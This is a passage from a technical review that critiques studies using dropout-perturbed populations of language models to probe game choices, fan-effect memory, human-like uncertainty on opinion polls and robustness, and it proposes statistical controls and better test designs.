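The two stories differ in more than their stakes. Only the life support prompt mentions death, which it links to the cooperative option and then lists as something the speaker does not want. A model could give "worst" a high probability after that option without weighing the payoffs. The payoff structure also differs. In the life support story, cooperation is no longer best for the pair, because the two live ten years in total if one person uses the life support alone and eight if both hold back. Keeping one story and changing only the numbers would isolate the effect of the stakes.

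Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* that GPT-4o cooperated excessively in economic games and responded little to incentives, while the reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximising its own payoff.

### The traveler's dilemma

In the traveler's dilemma, an airline has broken two identical antiques and asks each owner separately to claim between 2 and 100 dollars. If the claims are equal, each owner receives that amount. Otherwise, the owner who claimed less receives their own claim plus 2 dollars, and the other receives that same lower claim minus 2 dollars.

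Claiming 99 is never worse than claiming 100. If the other traveller claims 100, it pays 101 instead of 100, and if the other claims 99, it pays 99 instead of 97. The two pay the same against any lower claim. A perfectly rational player therefore rules out 100. Once 100 is ruled out, 98 beats 99 for the same reason, and the argument continues down to 2 dollars, the Nash equilibrium. In experiments, people usually claim amounts in the mid-90s, but they claim less when the penalty is larger, although the equilibrium is the same. To explain this, Roberts proposed in 2021 that people are not sure 99 is better than 100, so they never start this chain of reasoning.

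The Solar and Mistral populations were indifferent between 99 and 100 when the penalty was 2 dollars, and had a partial preference for 99 when it was 20. Roberts and colleagues see this as support for the 2021 explanation, since the models learned from human text.

The wording of the prompts allows a simpler explanation of the results. According to the prompts, claiming 100 will probably pay 100 dollars, and claiming 99 will probably pay 101 with the small penalty or 119 with the large one. A model that favours larger numbers, as Solar and Mistral did in the points experiment, has little basis for choosing when the penalty is small and a clear one when it is large. It does not need to consider what the other traveller might do. The finding of indifference also rests on a non-significant result, with no equivalence test to support it.

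### The sliding-window hypothesis

Roberts and colleagues tentatively attribute the greater stability of Solar and Mistral to sliding-window attention, which lets a token draw only on a fixed number of the tokens before it (4,096 in Mistral). Information from further back has to pass through intermediate tokens, layer by layer. They suggest that this makes the model spread information more widely, so that dropout destroys less of it, but they call this reasoning inconclusive.

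Roberts and colleagues base part of their argument on the claim that Mistral's developers added a sliding window to Llama-2 and continued training from its weights. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) describe changes to Llama's architecture but don't mention reusing its weights. Many of the weights would not have fitted, because Mistral's feed-forward blocks have 14,336 inner units, compared with 11,008 in Llama-2 7B, and its 32 attention heads (attention computations that run in parallel) share some of their weights in groups, unlike those in Llama-2 7B. Any of these differences could affect how well a model tolerates dropout.

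Jiang and colleagues present the sliding window as a way to process long texts with less computation, and they do not measure its separate effect on benchmark scores. The game prompts are at most a few hundred words long, so the window excluded none of their text when the models answered. If the window made Mistral more stable, it did so during training, and the effect carried over to short texts.

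Solar adds little independent support because all its layers started as Mistral layers, although Roberts and colleagues write that only the initial ones did. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) explain in *SOLAR 10.7B* that they took two copies of Mistral's 32 layers, removed the last eight from one and the first eight from the other, stacked the remaining 48 and trained the result further. The stack included the sixteen middle layers twice, which might give Solar some extra redundancy.

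The evidence comes from three lineages: Mistral (including its descendant Solar), Llama-2, and Gemma. If one lineage happened to be more stable for an unrelated reason, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the one with the sliding window.

Later models allow better tests. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 does not use a sliding window, according to *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?* (2024), so its population could be compared with that of the earlier instruction-tuned version. Google instead added sliding windows to its later models, in every other layer of Gemma 2 and five of every six layers of Gemma 3, according to Raschka's online guide to model architectures. If the hypothesis is right, the populations of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 should keep more of the preference for points than the first Gemma's did. Versions of a model also differ in their training, so researchers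 would need to find the same pattern in both families before attributing it to the window.

### Matching the damage across models

The same dropout rate may damage some models more than others. Mistral's feed-forward blocks are 30% wider than Llama-2's, and random losses tend to average out better over more units. Solar has 50% more layers than Mistral, so masks interfere with its computation more often. The models were probably trained without dropout. Llama-2 and Gemma may have lost their preference for points because the masks damaged their abilities in general.

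To test this, a researcher can choose a different rate for each model so that the general damage is equal. A convenient measure of damage is the rise in average loss on ordinary text, where the loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The researcher makes populations at several rates and records how far their loss rises above the base model's. The numbers below are invented.

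| Dropout rate | Rise in loss, model A | Rise in loss, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

At a rate of 0.10, model A's loss rises four times as much as model B's. A fairer comparison would use a rate of 0.05 for A and 0.10 for B, since each model's loss then rises by 0.10, so the typical probability of the correct next token falls by about 10%. If A keeps its preference for points at that rate, the original verdict reflected the strength of the perturbation. If A still loses the preference while B does not, the preference is more fragile in A.

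If a sliding window makes all of a model's abilities sturdier, the matched comparison will remove that advantage along with the unwanted differences. Researchers should therefore report results at a common dropout rate, to show how much dropout a model tolerates, and at matched damage, to show whether a particular behaviour is unusually fragile. The extra computation is manageable, since all the experiments in the strategic preference study took about five hours on a single graphics processor.

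## Memory tests and opinion surveys: what disagreement among variants measures

For each question, a population of variants gives a researcher a typical answer and a measure of how much the variants disagree. The game experiments relied on the answers. Two other studies by the same group examined the disagreement, which had previously followed typicality in the expected direction only in masked models. One study compared it with an effect from research on human memory, and the other with how people split in opinion polls.

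### The fan effect

The fan effect, which the psychologist John Anderson identified in 1974, is a delay in recognising facts that share features with other facts. Participants learn sentences that place a person somewhere, such as "The doctor is in the park", and then judge whether a given sentence was among them. The fan of a feature is the number of learned facts that contain it. If three sentences put someone in the school, the school has a fan of three, and people take longer to judge a sentence about it.

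Language models have no comparable response time, so Roberts and colleagues used the probability of the answer word, treating a lower probability as a sign of more uncertainty. They accept that probability and response time are not necessarily equivalent. Their first experiment also relied on a 1989 result from COBWEB, a program that sorts items into categories, in which the fan effect was a special case of typicality. A typical bird shares features with many other birds, so it is easier to confuse with them.

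For each of Rosch's ten categories, the researchers put a random half of the items in a list and told the model to answer "present" or "absent". Two worked examples followed, such as a magpie that was on the list and a kingfisher that was not. The prompt ended with "According to the list, robin is", and they recorded the probability of both answers. If models show a fan effect, "absent" should be less probable for a robin than for an ostrich when neither is on the list.

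The experiment used fifty variants each of RoBERTa, GPT-2, Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Solar, and took the median of each group's fifty probabilities as the group's answer. It was run ten times, with new variants and new lists each time.

Mistral and Solar showed a fan effect across a range of categories, but only for items missing from the list. The other four models had no significant correlation, though Llama-3 had a slight trend in the same direction. For items on the list, Mistral gave "present" a higher probability when the item was more typical, which is the reverse of a fan effect, and Solar had no consistent pattern.

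Roberts and colleagues explain the contrast with a deck of cards. Someone who finds the card they are looking for is certain that it is in the deck, but someone who doesn't find it may have overlooked it, and an ordinary card is easier to overlook than a striking one.

A simpler explanation for Mistral's results is that lists of birds usually include robins, so the model may give "present" a higher probability for typical items whatever the list contains. That would make "absent" less probable when a typical item is missing and "present" more probable when it is there, and Mistral showed both effects. A researcher could test this by asking about robins and ostriches after a list of unrelated words. If "present" is still more probable for robins than for ostriches, the effect has little to do with searching the list.

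The two successful models are also closely related, since Solar started as a copy of Mistral's layers. Because Roberts and colleagues ran every trial on populations of perturbed variants, the study cannot show whether the base models would have given the same result.

### People in places

The second experiment followed Anderson's design more closely and tested only Mistral and Solar. Each prompt listed 26 facts of the form "The Nurse is in the Studio", with occupations and places paired at random. Nine occupations appeared once, four appeared twice, and three appeared three times, and the same was true of the places. The model then judged whether a given person was in a given place.

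When the fact was missing from the list, both models gave "absent" a lower probability for people with a higher fan. Mistral also had a weaker effect of the same kind for places. This fits earlier research in which participants were slower when one object appeared in several places, but not when several people appeared in one place. In Solar, however, "absent" was more probable for places with a higher fan. When the fact was on the list, none of the correlations was significant.

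The human research predicts little or no fan effect for places, but Solar showed a significant effect in the reverse direction. Roberts and colleagues treat this as a disruption of the fan effect that agrees with the human research. If a reversed correlation and a missing one both count as disruption, almost any result for places would agree with it.

The queries also included people and places that were not in the list and so had a fan of zero. A model can reject these just because the word is new, without remembering any particular fact. Repeating the analysis with only fans of one to three would show whether the effect depends on the zero-fan queries.

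### The median as the group's answer

The median gives one number per item, so fifty answers are not counted as fifty pieces of evidence, and it removes most of the noise that causes attenuation. It also limits the effect of a few badly damaged variants. If 45 variants give "absent" a probability of 0.80 and five give it 0.05, the mean is 0.725 and the median is 0.80.

The median can hide a split among the variants. Suppose 26 variants give a probability of 0.9 and 24 give 0.1. The median is 0.9, although almost half of the variants give the opposite answer. If two of the 26 switch to 0.1, the median falls to 0.1. When the answers follow a normal distribution, the median also requires about 57% more variants than the mean to reach the same precision. Reporting the median together with the share of variants on each side would be more informative than reporting either alone.

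### Cut-offs chosen after seeing the data

Anderson found the fan effect in correct answers, so Roberts and colleagues wanted to analyse only the items that a model had judged correctly. To do this, they discarded every answer below a certain probability, which they call the noise floor.

| Model and experiment | Cut-off for "absent" | Cut-off for "present" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, category lists | 0.35 | 0.5 |
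| Solar, category lists | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mistral, people in places | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Solar, people in places | 0.45 | 0.4 |

They chose the cut-offs from the results, where the answers seemed to fall into a high group and a low group. They describe the floor as an empirical observation that needs more study. Solar's cut-off for "absent" more than doubled between the two experiments, so that cut-off is not a fixed property of the model.

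The researchers apply the cut-off to the same probability that they then correlate with typicality, which can create a correlation where there was none. Suppose "absent" has an average probability of 0.5 for both typical and atypical items, but a standard deviation of 0.05 for typical items and 0.20 for atypical ones. A cut-off of 0.35 discards about 23% of the answers for atypical items and almost none for typical ones. The remaining answers average 0.58 for atypical items and 0.50 for typical ones, which looks like a fan effect.

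Researchers can select correct answers without choosing a numerical cutoff by counting a model's judgement of a missing item as correct if "absent" is more probable than "present". Roberts and colleagues recorded both probabilities. This rule still selects on the outcome, but researchers cannot adjust it to suit the result.

If a cut-off is necessary, the researcher should choose it on one part of the data and test it on another, for example by choosing it on five of the ten categories and calculating the correlations in the other five. Splitting the ten repeats into two halves would be a weaker test, since the same birds and tools would appear in both. Plotting the correlation for every cut-off from 0 to 0.6 would show whether the effect depends on a lucky choice of cut-off.

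### No human-like signal in the variance

Roberts and colleagues repeated the first analysis using the variance of the fifty answers instead of their median and found no significant correlation with typicality. They take this as more evidence that disagreement among variants of causal models may not capture human-like uncertainty.

The finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because the value of a probability limits how much the variants can disagree about it. As in the typicality experiment, masks that shift the log-odds of every answer equally change a probability p in proportion to p(1 − p). This factor stays between 0.23 and 0.25 when p is between 0.35 and 0.65. If most of the answers were in this range, the variance would be nearly the same for all items even though the probabilities followed typicality. Here too, the spread of the log-odds would be a better test.

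### Thirty-eight opinion questions

Moore and colleagues' 2025 survey study used 38 questions that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, had asked between August 2022 and August 2023. Between 5,079 and 30,861 people answered each question. The questions have no correct answer, so differences in knowledge do not explain why people disagree.

Moore and colleagues measured this disagreement as entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of people who chose answer i. If everyone agrees, the entropy is 0. With two options, it is 0.33 for a 90–10 split and 0.69 for an even split.

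They showed each question with lettered answers to Llama and Mistral models of up to 8 billion parameters, both with and without instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests), and calculated eight measures of uncertainty. The last column of the table shows whether they found a correlation of at least 0.3, positive or negative, between a measure and the human data in most of the models.

| Measure | What it records | Runs per question | Reached 0.3 in most models |
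|---|---|---|---|
| Response frequency | Probability of each answer's letter | 1 | Yes, especially larger ones |
| Top-k entropy | Entropy of the ten most probable tokens | 1 | Yes, especially smaller ones |
| Choice entropy | Entropy of the answer letters | 1 | Unclear |
| Nucleus size | Number of tokens that make up 95% of the probability | 1 | Unclear |
| Vocabulary entropy | Entropy of all tokens | 1 | No |
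| Self-report | Probability of "best" and "worst" after the model's own answer | 2 | No |
| Population variance | Spread of each letter's probability across variants | 30 | Yes, especially larger ones |
| Population self-report | Self-report from every variant | 60 | No |

Moore and colleagues write that only three measures passed in most models, but then say that choice entropy and nucleus size did too, so the result for those two is unclear.

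Population variance is defined for each answer a as

PVₐ = σₑ(Pₑ(vₐ | q)),

where Pₑ(vₐ | q) is the probability that variant e gives to the letter of answer a after the prompt q, and σₑ is the standard deviation across the thirty variants. Despite its name, it is a standard deviation. If three variants give "A" probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the result is 0.1.

This measure has a value for every answer, so Moore and colleagues compared it with the share of people who chose each answer rather than with the entropy of people's responses. The correlation therefore measures whether the variants disagree more about popular answers, not whether they disagree more when people are divided.

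Popular answers can have a larger spread just because the model gives them a higher probability. For example, if every mask shifted the log-odds by about 0.2, whatever the answer, an answer with a probability of 50% would move by about 5 percentage points, while one with a probability of 1% would move by about 0.2 points.

| Answer | Probability from the base model | Expected spread across variants | Share of people |
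|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.048 | 70% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.038 | 20% |
| C | 0.05 | 0.010 | 10% |

The spread has a correlation of 0.81 with the human shares, well above the threshold, but it follows entirely from the base model's probabilities, which have a correlation of 0.98 and need only one run. Population variance and response frequency both did better in larger models, as one would expect if variance mostly reflects frequency.

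The threshold of 0.3 is also too low for 38 questions. A correlation of 0.3 from 38 independent values has a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.57, so it would not be significant at the 5% level for the measures with one value per question.

### Larger surveys without populations

*Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, August 2025) expanded the test to 2,998 poll questions from the Roper Center, an American archive of opinion surveys. Moore and colleagues left out the dropout populations and kept only measures that need a single run, because they wanted a signal available while a model generates text. Choice entropy, vocabulary entropy and every version of top-k entropy correlated with human disagreement at 0.5 or higher in all ten models.

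The models were much worse at predicting which answers people prefer. They picked the most popular answer 27% to 43% of the time, compared with 26.5% by chance, and their ranking of the answers was close to random. This counts against population variance, whose earlier success depended on matching the popularity of each answer.

Some of the strong correlations may come from the number of options. The maximum entropy is 0.69 with two options and 1.61 with five. A model that spread its probability evenly over the letters would have higher entropy on questions with more options, as people's responses usually do. Moore and colleagues apparently did not correct for this.

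In the next study, *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), Moore, Roberts and colleagues divided each entropy by its maximum. They tested 30 models on four sets of questions, again with single runs only. On 8,724 opinion questions with different numbers of answers, the correlations were significant but very weak. The correction may explain part of the fall from the previous study, although the questions and many of the models had also changed. The match was better on 421 general knowledge questions and almost absent when the models had to write their own answers.

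The August study also tested calibration, or how well a measure of uncertainty predicts the model's errors. On MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions, choice entropy was the best measure, with a mild to moderate correlation with whether the answer was correct. Most other measures were weaker, and in one instruction-tuned Mistral model their correlations had the wrong sign. The 2026 study found that instruction tuning reduced both calibration and the match between model and human uncertainty.

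### A new population for every question

The first survey study creates new variants for every question, which keeps one unlucky set of masks from affecting all the results. However, this also makes it impossible to separate a variant's general tendencies from its disagreement on a particular question.

Suppose some masks make a model favour the letter "A" in every question, and this habit gives the probability of "A" a standard deviation of 0.04 across variants. Disagreement about the content adds a standard deviation of 0.01 for a clear question and 0.03 for a divisive one. The total spread is √(0.04² + 0.01²), or 0.041, for the clear question and 0.050 for the divisive one, so a threefold difference in disagreement about content becomes a difference of only about 20% in total spread. With thirty new variants per question, the clear question would show the larger spread by chance about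 15% of the time.

With reused masks, the researcher can calculate each variant's average preference for "A" over all 38 questions and subtract it. The remaining spread is close to 0.01 and 0.03. The researcher can also treat reused variants as survey respondents and check whether a variant that favours one policy also favours a related one, which is impossible with 1,140 variants that answer one question each. The fan effect study used a good compromise, with one population for a whole list and a new one for each repeat.

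The same problem affects *Dropouts in Confidence*, an independent study of moral choices by Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026). They gave 32 open models scenarios in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, and compared the models' preferences with those of people in the Moral Machine, a large online experiment. When they applied dropout at a rate of 0.1 to the attention weights, 24 models moved closer to the human averages, seven moved away and one did not change.

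Kwon and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced overconfidence and link it to a rise in mutual information, which they define as the entropy of the average answer over all scenarios minus the average entropy of the answers to single scenarios. Mutual information rises when a model's answers vary more between scenarios, but if every scenario gets a new mask, the masks alone will increase that variation. The average entropy of single answers hardly changed, so the models were about as confident in each choice as before. With saved masks, the researchers could have separated the effect of the scenario from that of the mask.

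### When disagreement could add information

None of these tests shows that disagreement among dropout variants adds anything to the base model's probabilities. In the fan effect study, the human-like pattern appeared in the median probability but not in the variance. In the survey study, population variance passed the same threshold as the probability of each answer, which takes a thirtieth as much computation. Moore and colleagues left population variance out of the regressions that combined several measures, so they could not tell whether it would have improved the prediction.

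An independent test gives dropout only limited support. Manzo and Ive (2025), in *Hesitation is defeat?*, trained BERT to detect signs of fluid in the lungs from radiologists' written reports and ran it many times with dropout. They checked whether the model was more uncertain about reports that two labelling programs classified differently, a substitute for disagreement between doctors. The model's uncertainty, measured by both the standard deviation of the runs and the entropy of the average prediction, correlated only modestly with the uncertainty in the labels.

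Disagreement between separately trained models may be a better guide to human disagreement than disagreement among the copies in a dropout population, because separately trained models have not all learned the same things. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), ten language models and a crowd of people labelled the same texts. The probability that two random people would give different labels was 0.24 for the texts on which the models agreed most and 0.38 for those on which they agreed least. By contrast, according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the spread of one model's ratings correlated at most weakly with the spread of human ratings.

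In principle, a dropout population can still show something that a single run cannot. For example, the base model might give "yes" a probability of 0.5 on each of two yes-or-no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 0.5 in every variant | 0.9 in half the variants, 0.1 in the rest |
| Entropy of the average answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the variants | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
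| Difference, due to disagreement | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

The base model gives the same probabilities for both questions. But the first population resembles a public in which nobody can decide, while the second resembles a divided public in which most people have a definite opinion. This difference is detectable only if the masks change the log-odds by different amounts on different questions. If they change them by about the same amount everywhere, the spread depends only on the base model's probability.

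The 2,998 Roper questions are enough to test this. A researcher could first predict human disagreement from the base model's choice entropy and the number of options, then add the spread of the log-odds across a reused population. If the second prediction is more accurate on questions that were not used to fit it, disagreement among variants contains information that the base model's probabilities lack. The comparison should also include predictions from the internal activations of a single run, which take less computation. In the 2026 study, Moore and colleagues used these activations to predict human disagreement with a correlation of about 0.6 in one Gemma model, compared with 0.32 for the best measure based on output probabilities.

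## Nineteen models tested with dropout left on

Roberts, Moore and their colleagues used dropout to test particular behaviours. Caiado and Hahsler, who are not in that group, published a benchmark in March 2026 of how dropout at inference affects a model's ordinary accuracy.

The study covered 19 models with roughly 4 million to 350 million parameters, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Each model was first fine-tuned (given a short extra round of training) on two kinds of yes-or-no question. The "memory" questions came from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The "reasoning" questions came from HellaSwag, where the task is to recognise the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

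Each model then answered every test question 100 times at each of five settings. These passes used ordinary Monte Carlo dropout, so they did not create lasting variants like those of Roberts and colleagues. Caiado and Hahsler measured stability by the standard deviation of accuracy across the 100 passes. The table gives the average accuracy of the 19 models.

| Dropout rate in attention / feed-forward layers | Memory | Reasoning |
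|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0.804 | 0.508 |
| 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.792 | 0.492 |
| 0.6 / 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.479 |
| 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.538 | 0.494 |
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.497 |

Ten of the 19 models were more accurate without dropout than at a rate of 0.1, the rate PopulationLM uses. Accuracy fell most, from 0.735 to 0.497, in a RoBERTa model that had already been trained on SQuAD. The highest dropout rate lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points on the memory task and by one point on the reasoning task. Model size did not predict which models were stable.

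Caiado and Hahsler conclude that many models are unsuitable for uncertainty estimates based on dropout. They suggest that recalling a fact depends on a precise pattern of activity, while reasoning uses redundant pathways that survive heavy damage. (Their closing summary gives much smaller average losses, 8.7 points for memory and 2.3 for reasoning, and they do not reconcile these with the table.)

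### One collapse and many small changes

According to the benchmark's abstract, 53% of the models suffered severe losses of accuracy under dropout at 0.1. The 53% is the ten models out of 19 that did better without dropout, however small the difference. If dropout made no systematic difference, about half of the models would do better without it by chance, so ten out of 19 is no evidence of harm.

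The averages also suggest that most models lost little accuracy. Average accuracy over both tasks fell 1.4 points, from 0.656 without dropout to 0.642 at a rate of 0.1. If the RoBERTa model's two scores are also averages over both tasks, its loss of 23.8 points accounts for about 1.25 of those 1.4 points, and the other eighteen models lost about 0.2 points each on average.

A change of a point or two in a single model's accuracy is hard to interpret. If dropout changes ten of a model's 200 answers, six from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, accuracy falls by one point. Ten coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 75% of the time.

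The collapse of the RoBERTa model is far too large for this explanation. It is also surprising, because RoBERTa, like BERT, was originally trained with dropout at 0.1. Caiado and Hahsler think that special training on one task leaves a model with finely tuned, fragile representations. That may be right, but a score of 0.497 on yes-or-no questions is no better than guessing. The model had lost the whole ability that the benchmark measures, so the result is weak evidence about the stability of any particular behaviour.

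### Scores with no room to fall

The reasoning task has the opposite problem. Guessing gets half of the answers right on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, and the models averaged 0.508 with no dropout. Because they were already near chance, the small loss under heavy dropout is no evidence that reasoning is robust.

A fairer comparison uses the share of a model's skill above chance that survives:

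(accuracy with dropout − 0.5) / (accuracy without dropout − 0.5).

For memory under the heaviest dropout this is 0.033/0.304, or 11%. For reasoning it is −0.003/0.008, so the models lost all their accuracy above chance. The reasoning figure is too noisy to mean much because its denominator is close to zero, which is why the two losses are not comparable. The calculation assumes equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions. If 60% of the questions had the same answer, a model that always gave it would score 0.6, and 0.6 would replace 0.5 in the formula.

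Chance-level reasoning scores also explain why 16 of the 19 models scored higher on memory than on reasoning at the 0.1 setting. Caiado and Hahsler interpret this as a general bias of transformers towards memory, but their reasoning questions may have been too hard for models of this size after brief fine-tuning.

The label "memory" is also doubtful, because SQuAD usually supplies the passage that contains the answer and so tests reading more than recall. Comparing the two abilities would require tasks on which the undamaged models score about equally well, for example 0.80 on each.

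### What perfect stability can mean

Caiado and Hahsler report that the smaller models had perfectly stable predictions. A model also has a standard deviation of zero if it gives the same answer to every question. On 200 balanced questions, a model that knows nothing about the task and always answers "yes" would get the same score on every run, while an equally ignorant model that effectively tosses a coin for each answer would get scores that vary.

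| | Always "yes" | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation across passes | 0 | 0.035 |
| Accuracy on questions where "yes" is right | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy on questions where "no" is right | 0 | 0.50 |

The measure rates one of these useless models as perfectly stable and the other as very unstable. Both extremes occur in the benchmark, where GPT-Neo-125M, a small model in the style of GPT-3, had a standard deviation of 0.000 and RoBERTa Base had 0.034.

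With 200 questions, one changed verdict moves the accuracy of a pass by 0.005, so a rounded value of 0.000 leaves room for only about one such change in all 20,000 answers, unless changes cancelled out. Dropout would normally change a competent model's answers to a few borderline questions. A model that gave the same answer to every question, far from the boundary between "yes" and "no", would easily explain the result, but the averages cannot confirm this. The share of "yes" answers in each pass would show whether it happened.

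The smallest model very likely gives a constant answer. Caiado and Hahsler put the lower end of their size range at about 4 million parameters, but their list includes Hugging Face's *tiny-gpt2*, whose weights file is only 412 kilobytes, or about 100,000 parameters at four bytes each. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the model has roughly two parameters to represent each token and almost none for the rest of the network. It can hardly learn to judge continuations of a story, with or without dropout.

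GPT-Neo's result could also have a technical cause. In Hugging Face's *GPT Neo* documentation, the dropout settings for the body of the network have different names from GPT-2's and are zero by default. A program that used GPT-2's names to change them would leave GPT-Neo without dropout, and all 100 passes would be identical. Nothing in the published results shows that this happened, but a researcher can rule it out by checking that the probabilities, not just the final answers, differ between passes.

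The reverse problem may have affected ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. All passes should agree exactly when there is no dropout, but at the setting that was supposed to have none, ALBERT's accuracy varied between passes with a standard deviation of 0.0129. Its Hugging Face settings file, *albert-base-v2 / config.json*, sets dropout to zero in the body of the network and to 0.1 in the final layer, which produces the answer. If the benchmark's software changed only the settings for the body, the final layer kept its dropout throughout.

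### Error from masks and error from test questions

The standard deviation over passes measures how much the accuracy depends on the dropout masks. It does not measure how accuracy would vary on other questions of the same kind, because all 100 passes use the same questions. NIST, the American standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is accuracy across similar questions in general.

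For generalised accuracy, the test questions count as a random sample from a much larger pool, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. The standard error of an accuracy a on N independent questions is then

√(a(1 − a)/N).

Caiado and Hahsler give two different values for N, 1,000 test samples in the abstract and 200 in the method section. The 1,000 may include the questions used for fine-tuning. The RoBERTa model's accuracy of 0.735 has a standard error of 3.1 points if N is 200 and 1.4 points if it is 1,000.

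The reported standard deviations suggest that the number of questions, N, is 200 rather than 1,000. PyTorch by default draws separate dropout masks for every question, so chance errors are independent across questions and the standard deviation of the score across passes cannot exceed 0.5/√N. This limit is 0.035 for 200 questions and 0.016 for 1,000. RoBERTa Base's standard deviation of 0.034 is just below the first limit and more than twice the second. If N is 200, the model's answers were close to coin tosses from one pass to the next.

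Running more passes reduces the error from the dropout masks but not the error from testing only 200 questions. DeBERTa-v3-small, a later relative of BERT, had the highest accuracy at the 0.1 setting, 0.796, with a standard deviation of 0.0161 across passes. Averaging over 100 passes gives a mask error of 0.0161/√100, or 0.0016. The error from the 200 questions is about 0.028, nearly eighteen times larger.

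If the masks are stored and every mask meets every question, the variance of the average accuracy is approximately

σ²_Q/N + σ²_M/T + σ²_E/(NT),

where T is the number of masks, σ²_Q is the variance between questions, σ²_M is the variance between masks, and σ²_E covers cases where a mask affects some questions more than others. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication, recommend statistical models that split the variation in this way and also estimate how difficult each question is.

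The simple standard error fails in small tests, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed with simulated data. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the formula gives an error of zero, which is the same false certainty as a zero spread over passes. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval (among others), which runs from

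(a + z²/2N ± z√(a(1 − a)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, it runs from 0.84 to 1. For 0.735 on 200 questions, it runs from 0.67 to 0.79.

Neither kind of error shows whether dropout can flag individual answers that are likely to be wrong, as it did in *How Certain is Your Transformer?* (Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues, 2021). A model could lose some accuracy under dropout while its answers still vary most on the questions it gets wrong. Before judging a model unsuitable for uncertainty estimates, Caiado and Hahsler would have to compare the spread of its answers on questions it got right with the spread on those it got wrong.

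### Testing general ability alongside the behaviour

The RoBERTa model's collapse shows why a population needs a control task that measures general ability. Without one, almost any behaviour of that model would probably have looked brittle at a dropout rate of 0.1. The undamaged model has to do well on the control, because damage can't be detected if the score is already near chance.

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues used such a control in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026). They studied whether eight open models could detect disturbances to their activations, and first had to measure how much disturbance the models could tolerate. They showed each model two short sentences on different topics, applied dropout in every layer to one of them, and asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. The table gives the highest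 dropout rate before accuracy fell below 95%.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 0.46 |
| Mistral Small | 24 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.54 |
| Olmo 3.1 | 32 | 0.66 |
| Seed-OSS | 36 | 0.86 |

All the later experiments used rates below these limits. The limits vary widely between models, which is another reason to match the strength of the perturbation. They also rise with model size (Spearman correlation of about 0.9), whereas Caiado and Hahsler found no link between size and stability among much smaller models. Eight models from six families are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a result for models under 350 million parameters may not hold for those in current use.

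A dropout rate of 0.46 is probably too high for a population study. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed only one sentence of the prompt, while a PopulationLM mask affects all of it. Their questions were also so easy that a model could still pass after losing more delicate abilities. A good control would include some questions roughly as hard as the target task.

The main result was that, at high enough dropout rates, every model could identify the disturbed sentence with about 80% accuracy or better. A variant might therefore behave differently because it has detected the disturbance, even if the behaviour being tested is stable. This risk is smaller at PopulationLM's usual rate of 0.1, where six of the eight models were still at chance.

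Storing the masks makes the control more informative, because the same variants can be run on both tests. Suppose a behaviour disappears in 20 of 50 variants. If 18 of those 20 also fail the control and only two of the other 30 do, general damage explains most of the loss. If the 20 pass the control as often as the rest, the behaviour itself is fragile. Caiado and Hahsler discarded their masks, so their study does not allow this comparison.

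They also fine-tuned each model only once. Fine-tuning starts with random weights in the layer that chooses the answer and presents the examples in random order, so two runs can produce classifiers with different tolerance for dropout. The RoBERTa model's collapse could be a property of the model or of that one run. Repeating the fine-tuning several times would show which it is, and whether the stable models stay stable.

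## Models trained again from different seeds

Retraining a model with a new seed changes its random starting weights and the order of its training examples. The new model ends up with different weights, and sometimes different behaviour, even though the data, architecture and settings are the same.

Dropout variants all come from a single training run, so they cannot show how behaviour varies between seeds. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish an artifact (one trained checkpoint) from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, the training data and the way the starting weights are drawn. A dropout population supports claims about an artifact, but the sample size for a claim about the procedure is the number of training runs.

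### One hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run started from the same pre-trained weights, and only the random initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples differed.

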